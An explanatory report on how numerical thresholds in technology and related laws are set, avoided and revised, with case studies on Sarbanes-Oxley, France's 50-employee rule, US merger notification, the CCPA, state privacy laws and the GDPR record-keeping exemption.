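# How thresholds in technology law are chosen, avoided and revised

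## What a regulatory threshold is and how avoidance is detected

A regulatory threshold is a number in a law above which duties begin or increase. An employer in France takes on new obligations when it reaches 50 employees, and many companies that sell shares to the American public have faced stricter audit rules once outside investors held $75 million of their stock. In technology law, thresholds in privacy statutes are based on the number of customers a firm has or the records it keeps about them, those in online platform laws on users and revenue, and those in recent artificial intelligence (AI) laws on computation. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

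Any regulatory threshold gives firms near it a reason to stay on the side with fewer obligations. Economists have studied how many firms do this and how, mostly outside technology law. A threshold's effect is easier to see in employment, company reporting and merger control, where thousands of firms or deals fall close to the same number.

### Why lawmakers use numbers

Much of the cost of complying with a rule does not shrink with the size of the firm. A company of twelve people and one of twelve thousand may each need a lawyer to read the statute and a system for keeping the required records, but only the larger one can spread that expense over a big business. Exempting small firms therefore makes it easier for newcomers to enter the market. *Regulating Internet Services by Size* (Goldman and Miers, 2021) gives two more reasons for such exemptions. Larger services may cause more harm, in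 which case regulating them alone captures most of the benefit, and treating a very large firm and a newcomer alike can seem unfair. Goldman teaches law at Santa Clara University, and Miers worked on public policy at Google when the essay appeared.

A numerical threshold also saves the regulator effort. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies beforehand. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, links the dollar threshold for notification to the agencies' limited resources. The exemption for smaller mergers rests on an assumption that they rarely harm competition. If that is true, the threshold reduces cost and delay at little loss, according to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*.

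A threshold also makes it clearer which companies a law covers. If a statute applied to "large" platforms and left the word undefined, each company would have to guess whether it was covered, and a court might decide years later. Cho, Zhu and Busch (2023) observe in *Defining and Regulating Online Platforms*, a Congressional Research Service report, that greater clarity for companies, enforcers and courts may help a law work as Congress intended.

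The drawback is that size doesn't always match harm. A small merger can give one firm an entire local market. Goldman and Miers make a broader objection when discussing the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They argue that a good rule should bind everyone, and that lawmakers should drop a bad one rather than impose it on large companies alone. Their argument is strongest when a rule costs little to follow. When compliance has a high fixed cost, a rule can be worth imposing on a large firm but not on a small one.

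### Five choices behind every threshold

Suppose a country passes an Honest Reviews Act. The law and all its figures are invented. Websites that publish customer reviews and have more than 100,000 monthly visitors must check the reviews for fakes and report each year on what they removed.

The drafters chose the number of visitors as the metric, the quantity that the threshold counts. The number of reviews would have tracked the problem more closely, and revenue would have been a better measure of who could afford the checks.

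They also had to pick a level. The figure of 100,000 might come from an estimate of how many sites the regulator can supervise, from a share of the population, or from another statute that already used it. Round figures are common, and often nobody calculated them.

The counting rule specifies how to measure the metric. It determines whether a visitor who uses both a phone and a laptop counts once or twice, and whether automated traffic counts. It also fixes the period. A gift shop with 160,000 visitors in December and 70,000 in every other month is over the threshold if the count is based on the busiest month, but under it if the count is based on the yearly average of 77,500. The rule also determines whether two sites with the same owner count as one. A clause that counts the parts of a divided business together, or forbids dividing a business to escape a threshold, is an anti-avoidance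 rule.

Once a service or firm crosses the threshold, the Act could impose every duty at once or in steps. It could apply automatically or only after a designation, a regulator's formal decision that a particular service or firm falls under the law. Some statutes instead use a rebuttable presumption, under which crossing the number counts as proof that the firm belongs in the regulated group unless the firm shows otherwise. Goldman and Miers argue for a phase-in period, because a site that must comply on the day it crosses has to spend the money beforehand, and so may never cross. France went much further in a 2019 law. *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025) explains that many of the duties tied to staff numbers now bind a firm only after five consecutive years at or above the threshold, and that one full calendar year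 below it restarts the count.

The fifth choice is how the figure can be revised. If only parliament can change the 100,000, it may stand for decades. The Act could instead let the regulator adjust it, or provide for indexing, which is automatic adjustment to inflation, population or some other yardstick. The US merger threshold is indexed, and the Federal Trade Commission publishes a new figure each year. European Union law has an intermediate route, the delegated act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change details of a law without going through the full legislative process.

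### Ways of measuring size

Goldman and Miers compare five metrics for internet services and find none of them adequate alone.

| Metric | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the firm | Gives new entrants time to grow | A new corporate spin-off can be enormous, and a family business can stay small for decades |
| Employees | Easy to track and report | Online services gain users without hiring in proportion; volunteers and outside contractors do work that the headcount misses |
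| Market capitalization, the value of all a company's shares | Familiar for listed companies | Swings with investors' expectations; private companies have no market price |
| Revenue | Suggests ability to pay for compliance; listed companies publish audited figures | Private companies do not publish it; most of it may come from business the law does not concern |
| Usage | Shows how many people the service reaches | Mostly unaudited, and each service has its own formula; bots, spam and abandoned accounts inflate it |

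Measures of a service's size can give very different results. In 2021 Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, ran one of the world's most popular websites with about 250 employees and 120 contractors, so it was large by usage but small by staff or revenue. Conversely, a newspaper's revenue reflects its journalism and may make a tiny comment section look large. Goldman and Miers suggest requiring a service to meet several metrics together, such as revenue and usage, and averaging monthly users over at least a year.

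Platform laws rely on usage more than any other metric, yet it is the one with the least agreement on how to count it. Cho and colleagues found no industry standard. In the company filings they compared, eBay counted accounts that had paid for something in the past twelve months, while Pinterest counted logged-in users who had visited in the past thirty days. The search engine DuckDuckGo does not track its users, so it estimated their number by assuming that each person makes about 30 searches a month. User numbers can also change faster than any legal process. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, reportedly gained 70 million sign-ups in two days in July 2023, and its user numbers then fell 70 percent from their peak within two weeks.

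Training compute is missing from the 2021 list. Unlike the other metrics, it measures what goes into a product, so a developer can know the figure before the product has any users.

### Four ways to stay under a line

A firm could avoid the Honest Reviews Act by staying small. A site with 98,000 monthly visitors, for example, might stop advertising. This is lawful, but the firm gives up growth. Goldman and Miers worry about a related move, in which the firm sells itself to an established company that already has a compliance department, leaving the market with one fewer competitor.

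The firm could also choose a favourable way to count its users, such as leaving out visitors who never log in or classifying more of its traffic as automated. This is misreporting if the counting rule is clear, but it may be a fair reading of the law if the rule is vague. Online platforms have argued with the European Commission over such questions under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Splitting means dividing a company, service or dataset so that each part falls below the threshold. If a rule counts traffic by web address, the reviews site could move its hotel and restaurant reviews to separate addresses. If the rule counts company revenue, the site could set up subsidiaries. Goldman and Miers point out that splitting raises costs, because the parts lose economies of scale and need extra transactions with each other.

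The last response is to design a product to fit under the limit. The site could replace written reviews with star ratings if the Act's definition covers only text. Cho and colleagues expect some companies to modify platforms or hold back products if Congress writes targeted definitions. This response is most natural where the metric is a technical property of the product. For example, US chipmakers have built processors to fit within the performance limits in export controls.

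Some of these responses leave more evidence than others. Product specifications are often public, and subsidiaries appear in company registers, but a firm that decided not to grow leaves almost no evidence beyond its place in the statistics. It therefore helps to distinguish documented avoidance, where a filing, statement or investigation establishes what a particular firm did and why, from suspected avoidance, where there is only a pattern that avoidance would explain.

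### Bunching, step by step

The main statistical method for detecting avoidance is to look for bunching, an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold with a gap just above it. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, so if far more firms have 99,000 visitors than 101,000, a law that starts at 100,000 is an obvious candidate explanation.

An analyst studying the invented Act would sort websites into visitor bands of equal width and count the sites in each. The analyst would then set aside the bands around the threshold, here from 80,000 to 120,000 visitors, because the law may have distorted their counts. Next, the analyst would fit a smooth curve to the remaining counts and use it to estimate how many sites the omitted bands would contain if there were no threshold. All the figures in this table are invented.

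| Monthly visitors | Expected sites | Observed sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000–70,000 | 200 | 201 | +1 |
| 70,000–80,000 | 180 | 179 | −1 |
| 80,000–90,000 | 162 | 170 | +8 |
| 90,000–100,000 | 146 | 190 | +44 |
| 100,000–110,000 | 131 | 92 | −39 |
| 110,000–120,000 | 118 | 105 | −13 |
| 120,000–130,000 | 106 | 107 | +1 |
| 130,000–140,000 | 96 | 95 | −1 |

The two bands below the line hold 52 more sites than the curve predicts (8 + 44), and the two above it hold 52 fewer (39 + 13). The match supports the idea that sites moved from above the line to below it. To estimate how far they moved, the analyst divides the excess by the expected number of sites per band just below the line, 154 (the average of 162 and 146). The result is 0.34 of a band, or about 3,400 visitors. If we assume for simplicity that every site near the line responds, sites that would otherwise have had up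 to about 103,400 visitors kept their counts under 100,000.

The analyst then redraws the sample at random many times to see how much the excess varies by chance, and repeats the exercise on data from before the Act, when there should be no bunching at 100,000. Even if the result is clear, the analyst cannot tell which 52 of the 360 sites observed just below the line are there because of the law. Bunching is evidence about a population of firms, so on its own it can support a suspicion of avoidance but cannot establish it for a particular company.

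Several things can be mistaken for bunching. If the Act applies to sites with more than 100,000 visitors, owners who round 103,000 down to "100,000" appear exempt without intending to avoid the Act, and enough of them produce a spike. Misreporting is harder to classify, because firms that grow past the threshold but declare a smaller number avoid the duty without limiting their growth. Firms may also cluster around the figure because another law uses it. If a rule is based on share value and investors dislike it, a company's shares may fall once it becomes subject to the rule, which takes it back below the threshold without any attempt at avoidance.

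An absence of bunching is ambiguous too. Firms may not mind the duties, or they may mind them a great deal but be unable to control the metric easily. The method also needs many firms. Mikayelyan and colleagues left France's 250-employee threshold out of their study partly because only a few dozen firms are near it. A law aimed at a handful of giant platforms or AI developers covers too few firms to fit a smooth curve, so evidence of avoidance has to come from documents and products.

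### Securities law: a small and temporary effect

In 2002, after a run of accounting scandals, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on how companies check their own financial reporting. By most accounts, its costliest provision for small firms is section 404(b), which requires an outside auditor to vouch for those checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, exempted companies with a public float under $75 million. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, excluding those of managers, directors and very large shareholders. The SEC first presented the exemption as a delay and kept extending it, until Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010.

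Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, tested whether companies cluster below that threshold. Standard financial databases do not report public float, so a computer program extracted about 161,000 yearly figures from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015. The analysis groups the figures between $50 million and $150 million into $1 million bands and excludes the range from $66 million to $83 million when fitting its curve.

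Up to 2002 there is no bunching at $75 million, or at $57 million, its inflation-adjusted equivalent. For 2003 to 2015, the curve predicts 1,121 observations (each is one company in one year) between $66 million and $75 million, and the data contain 1,272. The excess of 151 is about 12 percent of the observations in that range, or roughly a dozen companies a year. The implied reduction in float is at most about $1.2 million, under 2 percent of the threshold. The years 2003 to 2009 account for 146 of the 151 excess observations, and the estimate of five for 2010 to 2015 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

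The gap above the line is only 56 observations, about a third of the excess below it, although the two should match if the threshold simply moved observations from above the line to below it. When Dharmapala uses the pre-2003 distribution to estimate what the distribution would be without the threshold, and scales it so that the two sides balance, the excess falls to 107 and the implied reduction to about $0.8 million. The effect looks modest either way.

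The decline after 2009 may mean that compliance became cheaper as auditors and lawyers learned the system. It may also reflect the end, in 2010, of uncertainty about whether the rules above the line would become heavier. Until then, a small company had reason to stay below the line and wait, because crossing it was harder to reverse. A company that had crossed $75 million kept its regulated status until its float fell under $50 million.

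Dharmapala notes that little bunching does not necessarily mean little burden, since the cost of holding down public float is unobservable. But the paper also reviews earlier accounting research that found companies managing their float. Some bought back shares or cut investment. Others released bad news in the second fiscal quarter, because the rules measure float at the end of that quarter. Companies likely to face higher audit costs also classed more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowered the reported float by changing only how shares were counted. If these methods were available and few companies used them, the burden of the duties was probably not severe.

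Ewens, Xiao and Xu used a related method and estimated higher costs. Their premise, set out in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2021), is that more bunching implies higher regulatory costs. A Cato Institute summary puts the present value of those costs at 4.1 percent of the median public firm's equity. Dharmapala objects that the calculation needs strong assumptions, in particular that companies lower their float only by taking on debt. The estimate covers a wider set of disclosure and control rules than section 404(b), so the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers. Both find that the pressure eased after the first years.

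### France's 50-employee line: the source of the count matters

French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, run a health and safety committee, and share profits with staff, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined tax records for 1995 to 2007 and found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp fall at 50. About 12 percent of firms at 49 stayed at exactly 49 the next year, against 4 percent of firms at 47. From the whole size distribution, including fewer firms at every size above 50, they estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. In their model, the loss to the country was 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

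Much of the spike, however, comes from under-reporting on tax returns. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated each firm's headcount from individual payroll records, using the same definition as the tax return, and the spike disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent right at the threshold. Under-reporting by one employee jumped at 50 employees, by two at 51 and by three at 52, in each case just enough to declare 49. Careless bookkeeping would not produce this pattern. Under-reporting also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with an active council jumped from around 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared headcount passed 49, which suggests that employees and unions relied on the published number.

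The most recent French evidence supports the same conclusion. In a study for France Stratégie, the government's policy institute, Mikayelyan and colleagues counted 1,213 firms at 49 employees and 537 at 50 in the 2018 tax returns, but found no marked pile-up in payroll data for the same year. Reporting headcount on the tax return is optional, a third of returns omit it, and nobody verifies it. The payroll data do show a faint surplus of firms between 30 and 49 employees, about 4,400 on average. If all of them had grown past the threshold, France would have had 15 percent more firms with 50 or more employees in 2018. That estimate assumes that firm sizes would otherwise follow a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but something other than the threshold could cause them to depart from it.

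They also tested for splitting and found none. Independent firms with more employees were more likely to belong to a group three years later, with no break near 50 employees. An anti-avoidance rule may be part of the reason. Under it, a court ruling or an agreement can treat several related companies as one "economic and social unit" and count their staff together.

Garicano and colleagues had already checked their results against payroll data and report similar estimates. They explain that their result depends mainly on the shortage of firms at all sizes above 50 and much less on the spike. So the spike at 49 is weak evidence that firms stopped growing, and the larger claim about the economy depends on how far one trusts the model. The two French critiques give good reason to discount that claim, though neither makes a new estimate of the national cost.

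### Merger notification: deals that moved below a raised line

Congress raised the minimum size for notifying a merger from $15 million to $50 million, effective in 2001. (The American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) describes the old test as $10 million of assets in the company being bought.) Instead of looking for bunching, researchers can use this change to compare the same kind of deal before and after it lost the duty to notify. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. Mergers between companies in different industries did not rise in the same way, so a general merger boom is an unlikely explanation.

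According to the American Economic Association's summary, the change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over ten years. The finding is that the duty to notify had been deterring deals, and that competitors went ahead with them once it was gone. These companies were not necessarily avoiding a rule, since the law had released them from it.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, argued that the study did not show harm to customers. A later analysis, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also associates the reform with a shift toward deals within the same industry, but finds that responses differed sharply between goods producers and services. The best answer to Stapp's objection comes from a single industry, US dialysis clinics. Research described in Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* found that dialysis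 mergers exempt from notification almost completely escaped enforcement and reduced the quality of care. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million.

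## Exempting small businesses from privacy law: California, other US states and the GDPR

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) was the first broad consumer privacy law in any US state. It gives Californians the right to learn what personal information a business holds about them, to make the business delete it, and to forbid its sale. The Act has never applied to every business. When it took effect in January 2020, it covered a company that did business in California and met at least one of these tests:

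- It had annual gross revenue above $25 million.
- It bought, received, sold or shared the personal information of 50,000 or more "consumers, households, or devices" in a year.
- It earned at least half of its annual revenue by selling consumers' personal information.

The revenue test covers companies that can probably afford to comply. The data-sales test covers data brokers, which trade in personal records and may have very few staff. The 50,000 test, which small-business groups feared most, covers firms that earn little but hold information about many people.

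### Half the initiative's figures

The Act began as a citizens' initiative, a proposed law that goes to a statewide vote if enough people sign a petition. More than 629,000 Californians signed, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Text of Proposed Laws*. The legislature then offered to pass a privacy bill, AB 375, if the sponsors withdrew the initiative. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2018) includes the clause that made the new law conditional on the withdrawal. Legislators wrote the bill's privacy provisions in about a week and passed it unanimously. The governor signed it on June 28, 2018, the last day to withdraw the initiative.

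The initiative also had three tests, which California's Legislative Analyst's Office summarized as annual revenue of $50 million, half of revenue from selling personal information, and the sale of information about 100,000 consumers or devices a year. The legislature halved the $50 million and 100,000 figures but did not change the 50 percent figure.

| Test | Initiative (withdrawn in 2018) | CCPA as passed in 2018 | CCPA since 2023 |
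|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million, indexed; $26,625,000 from January 2025 |
| People in the data | Sells information about 100,000 consumers or devices | Buys, receives, sells or shares information about 50,000 consumers, households or devices | Buys, sells or shares information about 100,000 consumers or households |
| Source of revenue | Half from selling personal information | Half from selling personal information | Half from selling or sharing personal information |

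The revenue and headcount thresholds were both cut exactly in half, which looks like the result of bargaining. Thresholds based on an estimate of which firms could bear the cost would be unlikely to fall by the same proportion. The state's estimate of how many firms the thresholds would cover came 14 months after the law passed.

Changing which people counted toward the threshold mattered at least as much as changing the number. The initiative counted only people whose information a firm sold, while the Act also counted people whose information a firm merely received for a commercial purpose, as nearly any business with a website or a customer list does.

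### 137 devices a day

In California's impact assessment, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues (2019) observed that any firm collecting personal information from more than 137 consumers or devices a day would meet the test of 50,000 a year.

Opponents adopted the figure. In December 2019 the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business lobby, published a warning titled *Will January 1 start date of new law be a green light*. In it, John Kabateck, the group's California director, said the threshold amounted to 137 transactions a day, which a restaurant in Napa or a food truck in Los Angeles could reach. Another speaker said one viral video could bring in 50,000 visitors without any steady traffic.

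The restaurant example is weaker than it sounds because a regular who buys lunch every day is one consumer, so 137 daily transactions can involve far fewer than 50,000 people a year. Kabateck also specified that the business must keep the customers' information for use, and a food truck that takes cash keeps none.

Website owners had more reason to worry. Traverse Legal's *How is “50,000” Counted Under the CCPA?* (2020), a law firm's advice to clients, explains that personal information included online identifiers, browsing history and internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify a connection to the internet. A device was any physical object that can connect to the internet, so a visitor who opened a site on a phone and later on a laptop could count as one consumer and two devices. The Act's phrase "alone or in combination" leaves room for adding the three together, in which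 case 16,667 such visitors a year, or about 46 new people a day, would have been enough to reach the 50,000 threshold.

Only Californians count as consumers, so a site with a national audience can have more visitors before it reaches the threshold of 50,000. Californians are about 12 percent of the US population. A site that drew visitors evenly from the whole country, each on a single device, would reach 50,000 Californians at roughly 417,000 American visitors a year, which is still modest for a website.

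The counting rule was also unsettled when the law took effect. Traverse Legal noted that the February 2020 draft regulations excluded IP addresses that a business could not reasonably link to a particular person or household. The Attorney General removed that passage from the next draft in March, so a small site that kept ordinary server logs could not be sure whether it was over the threshold.

### Between 15,643 and 570,066 firms

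The state didn't know how many firms the Act covered. Roland-Holst and colleagues estimated that it covered between 15,643 and 570,066 California businesses.

The lower figure uses only the revenue test. Census data group firms by number of employees and omit revenue, so the assessment team assumed that each employee brings in $100,000 a year, which means a firm passes $25 million at 250 employees. The team counted all 9,858 firms with 500 or more employees and 37.5 percent of those with 100 to 499. That percentage may be a mistake, because 37.5 percent of the sizes from 100 to 499 are below 250 employees and 62.5 percent are at or above it. Using 62.5 percent would raise the estimate to about 19,500. Firms tend to cluster at the small end of any size band, though, so the published figure may be more accurate than the method would suggest.

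The upper estimates include firms that would qualify under the other two tests, for which there were no data. The team assumed that either half or three-quarters of all firms with revenue under $25 million would qualify, which gave about 383,000 and 570,066 firms. It cited a survey in which eight out of ten businesses expected to have to act, but acknowledged that the survey went only to sectors the law was likely to cover. The estimates range from about 2 percent to about three-quarters of California's firms, and almost all of the difference depends on how many small firms hold data on 50,000 people or devices.

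The cost estimates are also uncertain because they depend on how many firms the Act covered. Assuming 75 percent, the assessment put the initial cost of compliance at about $55 billion, or 1.8 percent of the state's annual output. It estimated $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $450,000 for one with 100 to 500. For a shop with $500,000 in revenue, $50,000 is a tenth of a year's sales, while $450,000 is 1.8 percent for a company at the $25 million threshold. These figures came from a survey of firms with more than 500 employees, and the team warned that they probably overstate what small firms would pay. But even a fifth of the estimated cost would be 2 percent of the shop's sales, still a larger share than the bigger company would pay, and this heavier burden on small firms is the usual argument for exempting them.

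The Attorney General's draft regulations added a higher threshold, and the basis for this one is clearer. Firms handling the information of more than 4 million Californians, roughly 10 percent of the state's population, would have to train staff and publish figures on the requests they received. The number of such firms was again unknown. Roland-Holst and colleagues assumed that every firm with more than 500 employees would qualify, and called the assumption "purely speculative". The final regulations raised the threshold to 10 million.

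### Proposition 24 restores the 100,000

In November 2020 California voters approved Proposition 24, which rewrote much of the Act. Its sponsor was Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer behind the 2018 initiative. According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*, Proposition 24 raised the threshold from 50,000 consumers, households or devices to 100,000 consumers or households. The withdrawn initiative had also used the 100,000 figure. The revenue threshold stayed at the $25 million set by the legislature.

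The new test, in force since January 2023, is much narrower than doubling the threshold alone would have made it. Devices no longer count. On one reading of the old test, a visitor with a phone and a laptop counted three times, so 16,667 such visitors were enough. A site now needs 100,000, six times as many. A firm that only receives information also no longer meets the test. It must buy, sell or share it, and "share" here means passing it on for advertising that follows people from one site to another. A family restaurant with a mailing list is unlikely to meet this test, but a website that lets advertising networks track its visitors still can, and it needs only 274 new Californian visitors a day over a year to reach the threshold.

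The 2018 Act called for the revenue threshold to be adjusted for consumer price inflation in January of every odd-numbered year, but it remained at $25 million until 2025, when the California Privacy Protection Agency, the regulator that Proposition 24 created, raised it by 6.5 percent to $26,625,000. The next adjustment is due in January 2027. The threshold of 100,000 consumers or households is not indexed. Legislators can change it, but Proposition 24 allows only amendments that are consistent with its purpose and advance it, so a bill to exempt more companies would invite a legal challenge.

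### Related companies and the difficulty of seeing avoidance

A company near the threshold might try to stay under it by splitting into smaller companies. The CCPA prevents some versions of this by also covering any entity that controls, or is controlled by, a covered business and shares common branding with it, such as a name or trademark. Owning more than half of the voting shares is one form of control. Proposition 24 narrowed this rule by also requiring that the covered business share consumers' personal information with the related entity.

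Suppose a retailer with $40 million in revenue moves its loyalty scheme into a subsidiary earning $2 million. If the subsidiary uses the retailer's name and customer data, the Act still applies to it. Under a different name, it falls outside the Act unless it meets one of the three tests itself. The rule also extends only from a business the Act already covers, and its wording does not add together the revenues of related firms. If the retailer divided into two companies of $20 million each, neither would meet the revenue test, so the rule would not apply. Another section of the Act is a better defence against such a split. It tells courts and the agency to disregard the intermediate steps of a transaction designed from the beginning to avoid the law, but this requires proof of intention, which is harder to find than a shared trademark.

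A firm can stay below the 100,000 test without corporate restructuring, by deleting old records, removing advertising trackers or no longer buying mailing lists. Some of this avoidance would have good results, since a site that stops sharing its visitors' data to escape the Act gives them part of the protection the Act was meant to secure. A firm that holds its revenue at $26 million to escape the Act provides no such protection.

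Bunching would be difficult to detect at either threshold. Dharmapala could use listed companies' annual reports, but many firms with revenue near $25 million are private and do not publish it, and no business has to report how many Californians are in its files. Tax records might show a cluster below the revenue threshold. There is no comparable source for the record count, so outsiders cannot distinguish a firm that trims its database to 99,000 people from one that never had more.

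### The same number in large and small states

Virginia passed a privacy law in 2021, and many states followed with similar ones. The usual test is whether a firm controls or processes the personal data of at least 100,000 residents in a year. A lower number, often 25,000, applies to firms that earn a large part of their revenue from selling data. "Controls or processes" is wider than California's "buys, sells or shares", so a Virginia shop that only stores its 100,000 customer records meets the test. Connecticut and several other states exclude data that a firm handles solely to complete a payment, so a food truck does not reach the threshold just by taking card payments.

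The 100,000 moved from state to state with little regard for population. The shares in this table use the 2020 census.

| State | Residents whose data bring a firm under the law | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| California (since 2023) | 100,000 | 0.25% |
| New Jersey | 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Virginia | 100,000 | 1.2% |
| Colorado | 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Kentucky | 100,000 | 2.2% |
| Iowa | 100,000 | 3.1% |
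| Connecticut, until June 2026 | 100,000 | 2.8% |
| Connecticut, since July 2026 | 35,000 | 1.0% |
| Montana, until September 2025 | 50,000 | 4.6% |
| Montana, since October 2025 | 25,000 | 2.3% |
| Maryland | 35,000 | 0.6% |
| Delaware | 35,000 | 3.5% |

To meet the threshold for number of consumers, a firm must handle the data of about twelve times as large a share of the public in Iowa as in California. Not all the states that chose a lower threshold scaled it to their population. Maryland and Delaware both use 35,000 consumers, though Maryland has about six times as many people.

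Suppose a company holds data on 1 percent of the residents of every state. Maryland's privacy law applies to the company, which has data on about 62,000 people there, but Virginia's law does not, even though the company has data on about 86,000 Virginians. Iowa and Montana also exempt it, at about 32,000 and 11,000 residents. Connecticut, where it has data on about 36,000 people, exempted it until the threshold fell to 35,000 in July 2026.

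A uniform threshold can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the cost of compliance depends on the size of the firm, and a business with 100,000 customers has roughly the same resources wherever they live. If Montana applied California's 0.25 percent, its threshold would be about 2,700 people, which a few local gyms would exceed. But each state counts only its own residents, so a company with 90,000 customers in each of ten states with 100,000-person thresholds holds data on 900,000 people and meets the main test in none of them. This problem is worst for small states, where even a large national company may have few customers, so they have good reason to set lower thresholds.

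In 2025, Montana halved its general threshold. It also lowered the threshold from 25,000 to 15,000 consumers for firms that earn more than a quarter of their revenue from selling data. Connecticut's 2025 amendment removed the size test for some firms. Its law now covers any firm that offers personal data for sale or handles any amount of sensitive data other than payment data, such as health information.

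Texas's privacy law, in effect since July 2024, exempts businesses that the US Small Business Administration, a federal agency, defines as small, rather than setting a threshold for the number of consumers whose data a business handles. The agency sets a separate limit for each industry, based on annual receipts for most shops and services and on the number of employees for most manufacturers, some of which qualify with more than 1,000 employees. The agency counts a company's affiliates toward its total, so splitting a company up does not help it qualify, and it reviews its dollar limits for inflation at least every five years. Texas therefore did not have to draft its own rules for preventing avoidance or revising the limits. The one duty that applies to small firms is to get a person's consent before selling their sensitive data.

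The drawback of this approach is that a company's size is a poor guide to how much personal data it handles. A software company with 15 employees and millions of users could be small by the federal definition, but it would be over Iowa's threshold if 100,000 of those users lived there.

### The GDPR's 250 employees

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law since 2018, has no general exemption for small businesses. A self-employed photographer must follow most of the same principles as a bank. One duty does depend on size. Article 30 requires organizations with 250 or more employees, and some smaller ones, to keep a written record of their processing, meaning anything they do with personal data. The record lists the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data and, where possible, when the organization will delete them.

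The 250-employee threshold in Article 30 comes from the EU's general definition of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the European Commission set out in a 2003 recommendation. An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either no more than €50 million in turnover or no more than €43 million in total assets. Article 30 uses only the headcount limit.

The GDPR's record-keeping exemption for small organizations has so many exceptions that hardly any employer can skip the record altogether. According to PPC Land's *GDPR relaxes record-keeping for companies under 750 employees*, the current exemption applies only if the processing is occasional, excludes special categories of data, such as information on health, religion or union membership, and is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A bakery with eight employees must record its payroll processing because it runs payroll every month,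 and the payroll probably includes sick leave, which is health data. The EU's data protection authorities confirmed in a 2018 position paper that a small organization must record its routine handling of staff data, though it may leave out processing that meets all the conditions.

### From 250 to 1,000

In May 2025 the Commission proposed to raise the limit to 750 employees and to rewrite the exceptions. The proposal was part of a simplification package called Omnibus IV, which also created a category for "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME definition but are still much smaller than the largest firms. According to the Norwegian site Europalov, the Commission argued that a company passing 250 employees meets a "cliff-edge" of new obligations that can discourage it from growing. The Commission counted nearly 38,000 small mid-caps in the EU.

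The cliff-edge argument is weak for the GDPR's record-keeping rule, because firms on both sides of the 250-employee threshold already had to keep a record. The French research on firm size did not test this threshold either. The argument fits the other laws in the package better, such as those on stock-market prospectuses and batteries.

The proposed employee limit went through three versions in five months. An early draft that the Commission sent to the data protection authorities in spring 2025 used 500. The formal proposal tripled every part of the SME definition, giving 750 employees, €150 million in turnover and €129 million in assets. Some member states then asked for 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, to match the position they had taken on a law about sustainability reporting. Most of the others preferred 750. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2025), a September negotiating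 note, records the compromise, which was four times the SME definition, or 1,000 employees, €200 million in turnover and €172 million in assets. To reassure the reluctant governments, the Commission and the Council planned statements that the figures would set no precedent for negotiations on the EU budget or state aid.

Parliament's committees also chose a threshold of 1,000 employees, and negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in June 2026. The agreed text, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), applies the record-keeping exemption to organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees, other than public authorities. The exemption omits the financial limits that define a small mid-cap, so a company with 900 employees and €2 billion in turnover would benefit from it.

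For most small firms the new exceptions matter more than the new threshold. Processing no longer has to be occasional to qualify for the exemption. Ordinary risk no longer triggers the duty to keep records, and an organization under the threshold must record only the processing likely to create a high risk. Handling sensitive data about employees because employment law requires it does not automatically count as high risk. The eight-person bakery, nominally exempt since 2018, can stop keeping a record of its payroll processing.

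The committees had wanted firms to keep records of any processing that is a core activity, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards the extension of certain mitigating measures*. The agreed text keeps this duty for organizations whose core activities oblige them to appoint a data protection officer, such as those that regularly monitor people on a large scale. A 30-person company that tracks the location of a million phone users must still keep records.

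The European Parliament approved the package in late November 2026, with between 572 and 627 votes in favour of each of its four texts, according to the Czech news report *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (První zprávy, 2026). As of November 27, the measures still needed formal adoption by the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The 250-employee rule and its old exceptions still apply until the measures enter into force.

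Once they do, the threshold will have a practical effect for the first time. A company with fewer than 1,000 employees will have to record only its risky uses of personal data. When it hires its thousandth employee, it will have to record all of them, including payroll and customer lists. The agreed text does not index the figure, but it calls on the Commission to report within five years on the small mid-cap definition, including whether inflation and market developments justify new thresholds.

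## Counting records: health data breaches and limits on sending data abroad

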